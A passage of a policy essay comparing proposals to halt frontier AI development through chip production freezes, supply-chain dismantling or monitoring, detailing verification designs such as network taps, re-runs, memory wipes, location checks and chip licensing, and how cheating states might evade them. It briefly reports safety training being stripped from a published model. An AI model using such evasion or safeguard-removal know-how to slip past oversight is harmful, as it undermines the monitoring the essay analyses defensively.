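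Sharing algorithms would not make the two countries equal, however, if one had many more chips. Alexander calculates that if the US economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the American economy could be nine times larger within ten years and "could easily crush its rival". In the scenario, the governments confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties can monitor. They would still have to agree on how many chips each country could add, and the United States would be negotiating away an advantage in hardware as well as software.

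The location of the factories complicates the bargain. Alexander places them in the US, China or "client states kept on very short leashes", but the most important ones are in Taiwan. Friedman objects that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have interests of their own and would demand security guarantees, access to technology or a share of the profits. Krier complained that the plan leaves out what happens to Taiwan. AI Futures Project responded to that part of his critique by explaining why China would want a deal, but did not answer the question about Taiwan.

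## The case for stopping production

MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A both let factories keep making AI chips, so both need inspectors who can keep up with the output for as long as the agreement lasts. Supporters of a freeze want to avoid that task and expect a closed factory to be easier to check than a steady flow of chips. They also want any breakout to be slow, which is unlikely if the chips already exist.

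They disagree about how much to stop. Three proposals from 2026 show the range:

| | Hardware moratorium | Dismantling the supply chain | Forethought's software-first plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data-centre AI chips | None | None | None at first |
| Existing AI chips | Stay in use | Owners give up most or all of them | Stay in use |
| Factories | Stop making AI chips | Close and lose their most advanced machines | No new ones |
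| AI progress | Continues as far as existing chips allow | Largely stops | Continues slowly, through better software |

### Why a ban might be easier to enforce

The AI researcher David Krueger makes the general argument for stopping production in *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it* (2026). If factories keep making chips, a shipment may eventually go missing. Even if the United States had lost it by accident, China would have to take its word or prepare for the worst. Krueger fears that such disputes could quickly lead to war.

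Even very good tracking would miss some chips. Suppose factories made ten million H100-equivalents a year and inspectors accounted for 99.9 percent. The other 10,000, gathered in one place, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, in about three days. A freeze wouldn't recover chips that were already missing, but it would keep new production from adding to them.

Krueger also doubts that negotiators could define a safe set of permitted uses. An existing model can help advance AI without further training, for instance by automating research into better tools for it to use. Governments could restrict what people ask a model to do, but a user could split a forbidden project into harmless-looking requests. A production freeze doesn't solve this problem, because the chips already in data centres could still do the work. This is a reason to remove existing chips as well, which Krueger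 favours.

His last point is the risk of breakout, in which a government with plenty of chips renounces the agreement and uses them however it likes. It might train a new model in months or adapt an existing one in days. If the chips and factories no longer existed, the other parties would probably have years to negotiate. Restrictions built into chips might slow a violator, but Krueger considers them immature and expects the US or China to find ways around them. In testimony to the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee (published by openparliament.ca), he recommended that governments stop building the chips and stop maintaining the factories, because technical verification would be more complicated and "less robust".

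Krueger deliberately leaves politics out of this comparison. One reader objected that a policy can be easier to enforce and still be the worse choice if it gives up large benefits or nobody will agree to it. The objection is fair, but its strength differs for each of the three proposals.

### Halting the production and sale of new chips

In *We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026), technology executive Knaan Harpaz proposes a complete halt to the production and sale of new AI chips for data centres that train models. Governments would enforce it through export controls on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and agreements on chip fabrication. Harpaz wants the halt soon and accepts that it would cost trillions of dollars.

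The wording leaves a gap, because a manufacturer could keep selling the same chips for inference. A workable ban would have to cover all data-centre AI chips, but it could exempt phones and laptops. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on phones and laptops would take 5 to 10 percent of all those in the world. The largest successful training run on scattered hardware has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips.

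Enforcement could focus on a few companies that have no substitute. *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage if* lists four: Zeiss (the German company that makes the optics for ASML's machines), ASML, TSMC and Nvidia. But TSMC already owns many of ASML's machines, so an export ban alone would mainly stop it from expanding, and SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips without the most advanced machines. The moratorium would therefore need the consent of Taiwan and China as well as the countries that supply the equipment.

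Much of the case for stopping production concerns models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. Knaan Harpaz cites estimates that these models trail the best private ones by about three to fifteen months. Researchers removed the safety training from one of them, Meta's Llama 3 70B, in under an hour for less than $2.50. So even if the leading companies are careful, a similar model without safeguards may soon follow. A chip shortage would make that model harder to train, but would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

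The existing stock might also be enough for a dangerous training run, as Knaan Harpaz admits. A production freeze would only cap the size of such runs, and the cap would depend heavily on when the freeze began. With output tripling each year, a freeze that began a year earlier would leave about a third as many chips.

Delay would also make a moratorium politically harder. By early 2026, seven technology companies made up 34 percent of the S&P 500's value, and AI investment had accounted for 20 to 40 percent of American economic growth in 2025. Knaan Harpaz expects a moratorium to cause a severe fall in share prices and probably a recession, and thinks that within a few years no government would dare to impose one.

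Governments would lift the moratorium in small steps, so that developers could not apply years of accumulated algorithmic improvements to a sudden, large supply of new chips. Knaan Harpaz tentatively suggests three conditions for taking the first step: researchers understand models well enough to guarantee how they will behave, nobody can strip the safeguards from published models, and countries have agreed on monitoring and enforcement. Harpaz knows of no promising research on protecting published models, so a moratorium that depended on the second condition could last a very long time.

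### Removing the chips and the factories

Factories that had only paused could restart quickly if the agreement collapsed. A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A asked on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk, why governments with enough resolve for that plan couldn't dismantle the supply chain instead. Under this proposal, governments would destroy a large share of the existing chips, along with the fabs, the lithography machines and the equipment that makes those machines. They would also disperse the engineering teams so that the companies' knowledge disappeared.

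The reader estimates that countries would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train cutting-edge models again, even if they hurried. Diplomats could use that time to revive the agreement. The figure is a guess, though it is close to MIRI's estimate. Rebuilding would go faster if the original engineers were still available, so governments might have to monitor them for years. Governments could also offer owners more than the market price for their chips, which might persuade some to hand over undeclared ones.

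AI Futures Project treats a long shutdown, which it calls Plan S, as a serious alternative. A member of the team said that dismantling the supply chain was "plausibly as good or better than Plan A", but was not sure.

In the thread, the reader also first thought that dismantling would cost investors at most twice as much as Plan A, because Plan A would disappoint their hopes of unlimited growth too. After others pointed out that Plan A allows a boom within its limits, the reader guessed that its initial stock market crash would be 30 to 50 percent as large as the one after dismantling, and argued that either crash would be big enough to provoke an outcry from industry.

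A larger disagreement was about what the extra time would be good for. The reader hoped that a century without advanced AI would make the world safer, and that the great powers might become as friendly as France and Germany have since 1926. A contributor to the scenario answered that a pause brings much less benefit if AI neither improves nor does much useful work in the meantime. Whether dismantling looks like a waste of years therefore depends on whether one trusts AI systems to help solve the safety problem.

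### Freezing hardware while software improves

Tom Davidson of Forethought suggests a reversal of Plan A in which governments would ban new computing capacity and new fabs, then let companies slowly make their models more capable through better software. This involves training better models, so it is not a plan for a strict training halt, but it could follow one if governments wanted to resume development and had to choose what to allow first.

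Davidson's main worry about Plan A is that its growing stock of chips would speed up AI development after a collapse and let many more companies and countries join the race. This matters little to someone who thinks uncontrolled AI development will almost certainly end in extinction anyway, but far more to someone who expects that a chip shortage would otherwise keep progress gradual. A reader of the Forethought critique on LessWrong doubts that current AI methods are close to producing explosive progress, but would still restrict chips and chip factories because a breakthrough could come at any time and would be more dangerous in a world full of chips.

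The argument for starting with a freeze rests on option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. It runs as follows:

1. Nobody can yet tell whether it is safer for AI to advance through more chips or through better software. The answer depends on whether rivals could quickly disable each other's chips after a violation, whether they could rule out secret projects, and whether companies could stop their algorithms from leaking.
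2. Governments will learn much more about these questions over time.
3. If they begin with a freeze and better software turns out to be too dangerous, they can allow more chips, although new capacity would take a while to arrive.
4. If they begin by expanding production and their safeguards turn out to be unreliable, they will have to destroy data centres and factories of enormous value. The owners will resist. As a small preview, Davidson points to Nvidia's successful lobbying against American export controls on its chips.
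5. Governments should therefore begin with the choice that is easier to reverse, and freeze hardware.

The third step is somewhat optimistic, because idle factories lose staff and suppliers, and new factories take years to build. Still, the political difference is real, because the industry would welcome the end of a freeze but not the destruction of its property.

The more serious weakness is that Davidson's plan keeps the option of adding chips later but allows software progress, which is even harder to reverse because nobody can take back a published algorithm. This matters less during a training halt, because developers could not test new methods in large training runs. The option-value argument therefore supports a temporary production freeze during a halt better than it supports Davidson's own plan. It does not support dismantling, which is meant to make a quick restart impossible.

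### Leaks and unreadable models

Davidson concedes two further drawbacks. One is that companies that can't buy more chips have a strong reason to turn to efficient models with unreadable reasoning. He calls this "a big deal", but argues that developers will have to learn to control such models eventually. Under Plan A they would first build a very capable model with readable reasoning and use it to help with that work, while under a freeze they would rely on a weaker model but could more easily go slowly or stop.

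Algorithms also leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. To limit this, Davidson would have companies tighten their security and favour algorithms that work only on very large clusters. He would also have them design software and hardware together, so that the best software ran badly on anyone else's chips. That would be hard to do while no factory could make newly designed chips.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter adds that software is less predictable than hardware. Someone might invent a method that learns from far less data and keeps learning after training, and the United States and China would have to argue about which research to allow.

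Plan A has a milder version of the same problem, since it also tries to slow down algorithms. The LessWrong reader who proposed dismantling doubts that regulators could slow them by more than a factor of two, because officials would spend months on complaints about foreign companies while those companies' rivals copied the disputed technique. The reader is much more confident that governments can control physical objects. AI Futures Project says in *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) that a version of its plan that limited computing power instead of algorithms would be easier to enforce. One participant in the AI Futures Project thread thinks heavy restrictions on chip supply could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, even if algorithms kept improving.

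### Secret projects in a world with few chips

The AI Futures Project team's main objection to dismantling is that it would make hidden chips more valuable. One team member asked readers to imagine 2040, after the economy has adjusted to the loss of the chips. In this scenario, negotiations over a safe restart have gone on for years without result. Meanwhile, a secret project with 100,000 chips has made its algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient and is a few years away from automating AI research.

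The objection applies mainly to dismantling chips. The Plan A scenario has 200 million H100-equivalents, and a hidden cluster of 100,000 would be 1/2,000 of that. A production freeze would not change that ratio at first. If governments then destroyed 99 percent of the declared chips, the hidden cluster would be 1/20 the size of the remaining stock. If they destroyed all the declared chips, no lawful project could match the secret one.

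The hidden stock could also be larger. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate of how much China could divert in the year before a deal without giving the US clear evidence: between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Destroying 99 percent of a stock of 200 million chips would leave only about 2 million declared chips. The diversion estimate doesn't account for the chance that investigators would find the hidden chips later.

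The LessWrong reader answered that leaders who had blown up their own lithography machines would be truly afraid of AI and unlikely to build it in secret. If someone tried anyway, the reader put the chance that spies would discover the project above 70 percent, and expected it to be bombed once found. The reader also argued that most of the project's chips would fail after about five years, with no factory to replace them, and that a secret AI would have few robots and data centres to take over, whereas under Plan A it could seize part of a huge automated economy.

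Another participant replied that fear does not remove the temptation to cheat. Two rivals can each gain power by slightly exceeding whatever limit they agree on. The 70 percent figure is also only the reader's guess. A cautious government would want to find most of the undeclared chips before destroying its own, which it could then do in stages as it grew more confident in the search.

### What chip users would lose

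Data-centre AI chips are also used for scientific computing, weather modelling, medical imaging and financial modelling, and Knaan Harpaz acknowledges that a moratorium would disrupt all of these. The disruption would be gradual because existing chips would keep running. At first, users would lose only the extra capacity they had hoped for. Later, as chips failed, they would have to share a shrinking supply.

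In a permanent shortage, AI companies might outbid hospitals and weather offices. Governments could reserve some capacity for public uses, but they would then be deciding who may use computing power across much of the economy. Dismantling would force them to make those decisions at once.

Some buyers would gain. If memory makers stopped supplying AI chips, they could produce far more memory for phones and laptops.

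Safety researchers also need chips. Knaan Harpaz thinks the existing stock would support their work for years without larger training runs. That seems plausible under a moratorium, since a small share of today's chips would support a lot of research, but dismantling would leave researchers with few chips or none.

### Checking the halt without governable chips

A freeze would also block governable chips, such as those that can report their location, because they would be new chips. A strict freeze would even forbid owners from destroying legacy chips and replacing them with governable ones, although such swaps would not increase the total number of chips. Inspectors would have to rely on today's hardware until the freeze ended.

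Knaan Harpaz, who has little faith in limits on training, accepts this. Under a production freeze, governments would check only that nobody was making chips. A leading fab costs more than $20 billion and draws gigawatts of power, so it would be very hard to hide. A few smuggled chips would not matter, because frontier training takes more than 50,000.

That threshold is far too high for a strict training halt. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the limit in MIRI's draft in about a month. A government could also break the halt with its existing data centres, and checks on factories would not detect this.

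Like Scher and colleagues, supporters of a moratorium who also want a verified halt would therefore need a record of where the chips are and evidence of how their owners use them. A freeze would make the record easier to keep, because inspectors would count the stock once, the number could only fall after that, and any newly made AI chip would be proof of a violation. A freeze would not make it easier to get evidence of use from any one data centre.

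Dismantling would avoid most of this work, because inspectors would only have to confirm that owners had destroyed their chips and then search for hidden ones. Davidson's plan would add to it, because inspectors would also have to distinguish permitted research from research that went too fast. Under either plan that leaves today's data centres running, verification would depend on inspections, logs and retrofits for chips that were not designed for it.

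## The case for monitoring the chips that already exist

If inspectors could reliably check the chips already in data centres, verification would not give governments a reason to either make new chips or stop making them.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a MIRI working draft by Naci Cankaya, gives the most detailed design for such checks and invites criticism. Cankaya wants monitoring equipment that technicians can fit to existing data centres within weeks or months, using parts already on sale. It should cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. New AI chips would take years to arrive, and Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust them anyway.

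### From a customer's question to an inspection

The owner of a data centre would first divide its chips into groups, perhaps a few hundred chips in each. Guards, sensors and enclosures would make sure that data could enter or leave a group only through monitored cables. The process would then run as follows:

1. A customer's question enters the group through one of these cables, and the model's answer leaves the same way. A network tap, which is a device attached to the cable, receives a copy of everything that passes.
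2. The tap turns each batch of data into a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Anyone who has the data can recalculate the hash, but nobody can work out the data from the hash.
3. The tap sends the hashes to both the inspectors and the owner. The owner calculates them again from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the tap isn't leaking secrets.
4. The owner keeps the original data, along with a log of which hashes belong to which job.
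5. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the owner must feed the matching data into a small, isolated computing facility on its own premises.
6. Computers in the facility check that the data produces the recorded hashes. They then re-run the job with the model and settings that the owner declared, compare the results, and check whether the model and its use were allowed.
7. Only the verdict leaves the facility. If something is wrong, it can include the hashes of the suspicious data.

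The hashes leave the building before anyone knows which ones the inspectors will check, so the owner can't invent a false history afterwards. The inspectors never see the customers' questions or the model itself. They can also recheck old records with better software, so an owner who cheats could be caught later by tools that don't exist yet.

An owner that can't produce data matching a hash fails the inspection outright. If the data matches but the re-run gives a different result, the inspectors investigate whether the owner's declaration was false or something broke.

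Re-running must therefore reproduce the original answer very closely. This is hard because AI chips round their results, so the order of additions affects the last digits. Cankaya would have owners record the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how they divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has reproduced answers exactly for a small model, Qwen3 4B, using software that is not yet efficient.

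### Telling inference from training

Suppose a data centre answers 10 million questions a day, at 4 kilobytes per answer, and its owner secretly trains a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At one byte per parameter, the model is a terabyte, as much data as 250 million answers, or 25 days' worth. If several groups of chips trained it together, they would have to keep exchanging large updates, which would pass through the taps. The finished model would also pass through them when the owner moved it elsewhere.

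The owner could log this traffic as ordinary answers. But when the inspectors' computers re-ran the declared model on the declared questions, they would produce ordinary text that didn't match the traffic. If the owner truthfully logged it as a model, the inspectors could ask which model it was and whether anyone had approved it.

A careful owner who cheats might hide the data among genuine answers. If a share *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *n* records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, assuming that checking a false record always exposes it. With 3,000 checks, inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of catching an owner who falsified one answer in a thousand. That owner could smuggle out only 40 megabytes a day and would need about 68 years to move the whole model. Inspectors would not need more checks for a larger data centre,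 because the formula depends on the share of records that are false, not the total number of records.

Training inside a single group is harder to catch. At the chip speeds that MIRI's draft treaty assumes, a group of 300 H100s could reach the treaty's limit in about 39 days without exchanging anything with other groups. Inspectors might notice that the group was answering fewer questions than it could handle, but the owner could blame low demand.

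They could also order the owner to wipe the group's memory regularly and reload only approved models. A weekly wipe would erase the secret run's progress unless the owner could get the half-trained model past the taps and back again. Cankaya treats memory wiping as optional, but it looks close to essential for a strict training halt.

The owner might also try to send data out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks blocking such leaks completely is unrealistic, but keeping them below a few kilobits per second with filters, enclosures and jammers is much more achievable. At one kilobit per second, sending out the terabyte would take about 250 years. However, manufacturers make today's high-security power filters in small numbers and largely by hand, so equipping every large data centre would require a new product.

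### Doing without a chip that both sides trust

Rival governments would have good reason to suspect each other's electronics. Cankaya points to researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with very simple chips. Cankaya therefore advises researchers to put much less effort into AI chips meant to be trusted by two rival states.

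Under this design, the owner, the inspectors and a third party would each put a computer it trusted in the isolated facility, preferably from different suppliers. All three computers would receive the same data, and a verdict could leave the facility only if their results matched. The owner could not force through a false "pass" because the inspectors' computer would produce a different result. The owner would also see everything that left, so the inspectors could not secretly send out its data.

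Both sides would still have to trust a few simple parts, such as the splitters that copy the light signal in a cable. A basic splitter is two glass fibres fused together, and either side can examine it under a microscope.

Re-running a large model takes more computing power than a small, secure computer has, so Cankaya proposes letting ordinary AI chips do the calculations. The inspectors' secure computer would send such a chip the customer's question but not the answer that the owner had recorded, so even a sabotaged chip couldn't fake a match. A production freeze would not delay this kind of monitoring, because the inspectors could use existing AI chips for the re-runs and the taps don't contain AI chips.

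In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe a tap based on the same principle of mutual checking. They think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

As a fallback, owners could replace the isolated facility with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving that they ran a declared model without revealing the data. These proofs are slow. One system took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. But inspectors would need proofs for only a sample of requests. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all passed, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of requests had broken the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same assurance.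 Researchers also have not yet made the proofs reproduce the chips' rounding exactly.

### What the prototypes have shown

So far, the published measurements cover separate parts of the system. Most come from Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm.

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes tests on a 400-gigabit-per-second link. A server with a 32-core processor could hash all the traffic as it arrived if the packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but it fell behind with packets of 512 bytes or smaller. A specialised Nvidia network card, which would have been more compact, reached only 162 gigabits per second.

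The most advanced data centres already use 800-gigabit links and are starting to install links twice as fast. If inspectors had to monitor 10,000 cables or more, a full server for each cable would also take up too much space. Amodo expects some monitoring plans to need purpose-built hashing devices, which it has not yet made.

The number of cables depends on where the taps go. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on the boundary of a data centre would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's cost. For the earlier example of 100,000 H100s, that would be under $300,000. The estimate excludes the guards and the isolated facility, and it assumes total traffic is at most about a hundred times the volume of the questions and answers. Researchers still need traffic figures from real data centres to test that assumption. Monitoring permitted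 training runs would be harder, because the chips exchange far more data over internal cables.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a test of whether a machine's memory has been wiped. The machine fills its memory with numbers calculated from a starting value that inspectors supply. The inspectors then ask for the numbers at random locations and allow one millisecond for each reply. In the tests on ordinary server memory, recalculating a missing number would take at least 65,536 steps, and the processor could do only about 40,900 in a millisecond. A machine that answers correctly must therefore have stored the numbers, which leaves no room for a hidden model.

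Amodo first tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, wiping an attached drive and more than 1,900 megabytes of the computer's 2 gigabytes of memory. It then measured speeds on a server with H200 chips. From those speeds, it estimated that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting the disks.

Disks are the main obstacle. A one-terabyte drive took about 95 minutes to wipe because it slowed drastically after the first 12 gigabytes, and a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage could take more than 24 hours. A weekly wipe would then take up about 14 percent of the owner's computing time, compared with 0.4 percent for a 43-minute wipe. Amodo is considering wiping several disks in parallel or moving storage away from the chips. It also needs a way to wipe the network switches, where an owner could hide data. The 43-minute figure corrects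 Amodo's first published results, which left out part of the security requirement.

Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes two larger trials that are under way. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. It uses DiFR, which can check a re-run despite small numerical differences. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team decides how to test the equipment, attacks it, and publishes both failures and successes.

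Amodo gives no results or running times for either trial. The trials should be more informative than the component tests, because a cheat would look for gaps between components. Much of the engineering has not begun either. According to *Fides*, which describes an open-source test version of a network tap, Amodo graded 17 strands of work this approach needs and found four active, six not started and seven not on track.

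### How long retrofits would take

Scher and colleagues think that retrofitting existing chips with monitoring mechanisms could take one to two years if inspectors were already tracking the chips. They cite an estimate of about four years for making new chips with such mechanisms, so retrofitting would take two or three years less. But the retrofitting estimate excludes the research that has to come first. They expect it to take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a capable state trying to avoid being caught, so the whole process could take three to seven years.

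These estimates are for mechanisms that would let inspectors check chips remotely. Cankaya's taps require less new technology because guards would protect them, but "weeks or months" is a design goal, not a forecast. Alexander allows one to two years for Plan A's similar equipment. Until some such equipment works, governments would have to rely on the draft treaty's resident inspectors.

A production freeze would make the installers' job easier. If output kept tripling every year, a team that took a year to retrofit all existing chips would finish with only about a third of the stock covered. Once the equipment was available, builders could put taps in new data centres from the beginning, which would probably be cheaper than adding them later.

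### Chips beyond the taps

Network taps can only monitor data centres that inspectors know about. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their draft treaty covers every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, so many of the clusters it bans could escape notice. A separate search for hidden chips would have to take place before or during the retrofits.

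Owners must also let the inspectors in. Software updates sent from outside cannot replace inspections, because an owner can refuse to install them. If a government kept inspectors out of a known data centre, other governments would at least see the refusal and could respond. A government that voluntarily declared most of its chips and hid the rest would be harder to deal with, and Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to suspect the other of doing this.

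Friedman objects that no such system removes the need for trust. Governments would still depend on each other's declarations, the inspectors, the rules for classifying computing jobs, and whoever settled disputes. They would also have to believe that the other side wasn't using inspections to spy. Cankaya's mutual checks address the worry about rigged electronics fairly well, but they can't settle a dispute over what counts as training.

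False alarms could cause such disputes. Suppose one honest record in 10,000 failed its re-run because of a software bug or a cosmic ray. A data centre facing 3,000 checks a day would produce a false alarm about every three days. If inspectors treated each one as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, and if they routinely accepted excuses, a cheater could make the same excuses. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, but leaves the procedure for others to work out.

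The design also assumes that a cheater wants to stay hidden. Taps would immediately reveal an open breakout, but they could not stop it.

### What governable chips would still add

If taps and re-runs worked as planned, governable chips would mainly make monitoring less burdensome. Scher and colleagues hope that such chips would need fewer inspections and could be put to more uses.

Governable chips might also reduce the need to gather hardware in a few places. Under the draft treaty, a hospital with 50 H100s might have to move them to a larger, monitored data centre and use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues don't think this would be a great hardship, since many organisations already rent computing power this way. Still, some owners have good reasons to keep their data on site, and they might be able to do so if their chips could provide reliable evidence of how they were being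 used.

Cankaya is less hopeful about removing the inspectors. Cankaya writes in the draft that full protection against tampering by a highly capable state is "unlikely to be solved in the near future (if ever)", so someone would have to keep guarding the hardware, whether the chips were new or old. If Cankaya is right, governable chips would do little to reduce inspections at the large data centres of rival powers, where a government has the most to gain from cheating. They could be more useful at small sites whose owners lack the skill to tamper with them, but a cheat there could use legacy chips for as long as those remained available.

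## What new chips could prove, and when they could ship

Governable chips could provide evidence of anything from their rough location to the details of the work they have done. Within about a year, manufacturers could supply chips that report their location. Chips that could prove to a rival government how their owner uses them would take much longer.

### Timing a chip's replies

Interest in location verification has grown mainly because of smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls.

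GPS would be a poor way to find them, because a smuggler can feed a receiver false signals. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favours timing a chip's replies, which is less precise but harder to fake. The check works as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and records a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signature.
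2. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature. A correct one means that the holder of this key has just answered, since nobody could have signed the random number in advance.
5. The server calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be, given the time the reply took.

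Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the signal travels at speed *v* and the round trip takes time *t*, the chip can be no further than *vt*/2 from the landmark, so a reply after 1 millisecond puts it within 100 kilometres. It is usually closer than that, because cables bend, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Each landmark places the chip inside a circle, and the area where several circles overlap can be much smaller than any one of them.

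The 100-kilometre limit assumes that the signal travels through fibre. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster, so a cheat who built a radio link could answer within a millisecond from up to 150 kilometres away. That is the maximum distance for any kind of link, because nothing travels faster than light.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to tell one country from another, but a server in Singapore could not reliably distinguish a chip in the city from one just across the water in Malaysia.

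An owner can always delay a reply to make a chip seem further away. The server then can't confirm the chip's location, so regulators would have to treat a missing or late reply as a warning sign. Making a chip seem closer is harder but not impossible. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a cheat could use private fibre lines, which are faster than ordinary internet routes. This would fool a server that estimated distance from typical internet delays. A server that used the physical limit on signal speed would not be fooled, but it could only place the chip within a larger circle.

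A thief who extracted the chip's secret key could put it in an ordinary computer near the landmark and move the chip anywhere. Nvidia's H100s have such keys, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it is unclear how well the company has secured them. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified up to 100 percent of chips in small tests, but a global system would have to tell millions apart.

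The checks are cheap, at an estimated cost of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, according to Avellar and Grunewald. They also point out that the checks can't begin until someone installs and connects the chip, so the checks wouldn't detect a theft from a lorry or warehouse when it happened.

Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than location checks in the more than 10 million scenarios that CSET's researchers simulated. Inspections can also fail. American prosecutors allege that smugglers linked to the server maker Super Micro sent the real servers to China, then showed inspectors dummies with copied serial numbers. Inspections are still useful for following up a suspicious reply to a location check, as CSET recommends.

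Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send in specific chips, chosen at random, within 24 to 48 hours. If 1 percent of a company's chips had gone missing, 300 requests would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. The method needs no special hardware, so it would also work for legacy chips. Inspectors would have to examine the chips they received, because an owner might send a different chip with a forged serial number.

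### What a location leaves out

During a training halt, location checks could help inspectors confirm that a new chip had reached its declared data centre and stayed in the area. Checks accurate to only 20 miles would not detect the owner moving the chip to a secret building across town.

They would also fail to detect a violation inside the declared building. The 100,000 H100s in the earlier example would respond to the landmarks in the same way whether they were serving customers or training a banned model. The responses also wouldn't identify the customers, who might be using the chips over the internet from another country. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

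The article also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale. Nvidia's location software now covers more than 100,000 chips, which weakens that claim, but the article's point about use still holds. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department addressed remote use through separate rules that require licences to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries.

### Licensing a chip's work

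Chip licensing could limit how much work a chip does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms from an engineering perspective and describes a detailed licensing design by the researcher James Petrie.

In this design, the chip generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer. The issuer signs a licence containing that number and a permitted amount of computation. The chip checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuits, then adds the permitted amount to its allowance, which falls as the chip works. The random number is new each time, so the owner can't reuse an old licence or copy one from another chip.

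Petrie would spread this check across thousands of small security blocks, each controlling some circuitry that the chip needs, so disabling one block would not unlock the whole chip. A block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that the blocks would have to be larger, because protection against physical attacks also takes up space.

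When the allowance runs out, Petrie's blocks make the chip produce errors until it is useless. A milder scheme from the think tank RAND would reduce an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal performance. This could make smuggling unprofitable, but it might allow too much computing for a strict halt. At 1 percent, a site with 100,000 H100s would still have the computing power of 1,000, enough to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about a month.

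H100s already have counters for their operations, memory use and traffic with other chips. The cheapest approach would be to adapt these to measure how much of a licence's allowance a chip has used. But Nvidia built the counters to find faults, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat.

Even a perfect counter would measure only how much computation a chip had done. At the rate assumed earlier, the 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in a week, 24 times the draft treaty's limit for a training run. To rule out a run over that limit through the allowance alone, an issuer would have to stop the whole site after about seven hours. A licence that allowed enough computation for ordinary inference would therefore also allow more than enough for banned training.

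Designers could also restrict networking. One proposal would let a chip exchange data quickly with a small, approved group of chips but limit its connections outside the group to less than a gigabyte per second. This would hinder ordinary large-scale training. But Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at normal internet speeds, in one case with computers that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A limit strict enough to stop such methods might also interfere with legitimate work, and nobody has yet calculated where to set it.

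The issuer could be the manufacturer, a national regulator or a group of governments. It could also use licences as a remote off switch. China is unlikely to accept licences that only an American company or agency can renew, and the United States would have the same objection to Chinese ones. Petrie and colleagues have suggested requiring all or most of a group of governments to approve licences.

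Multiparty control, in which a large training run needs every party's cryptographic approval, would suit a halt better than an allowance would because it applies specifically to training. But Ansari rates it "speculative", the lowest grade in the review, because it has no prototype and nobody has settled who would hold the keys or what would happen if one government did not reply.

### Checking declared work

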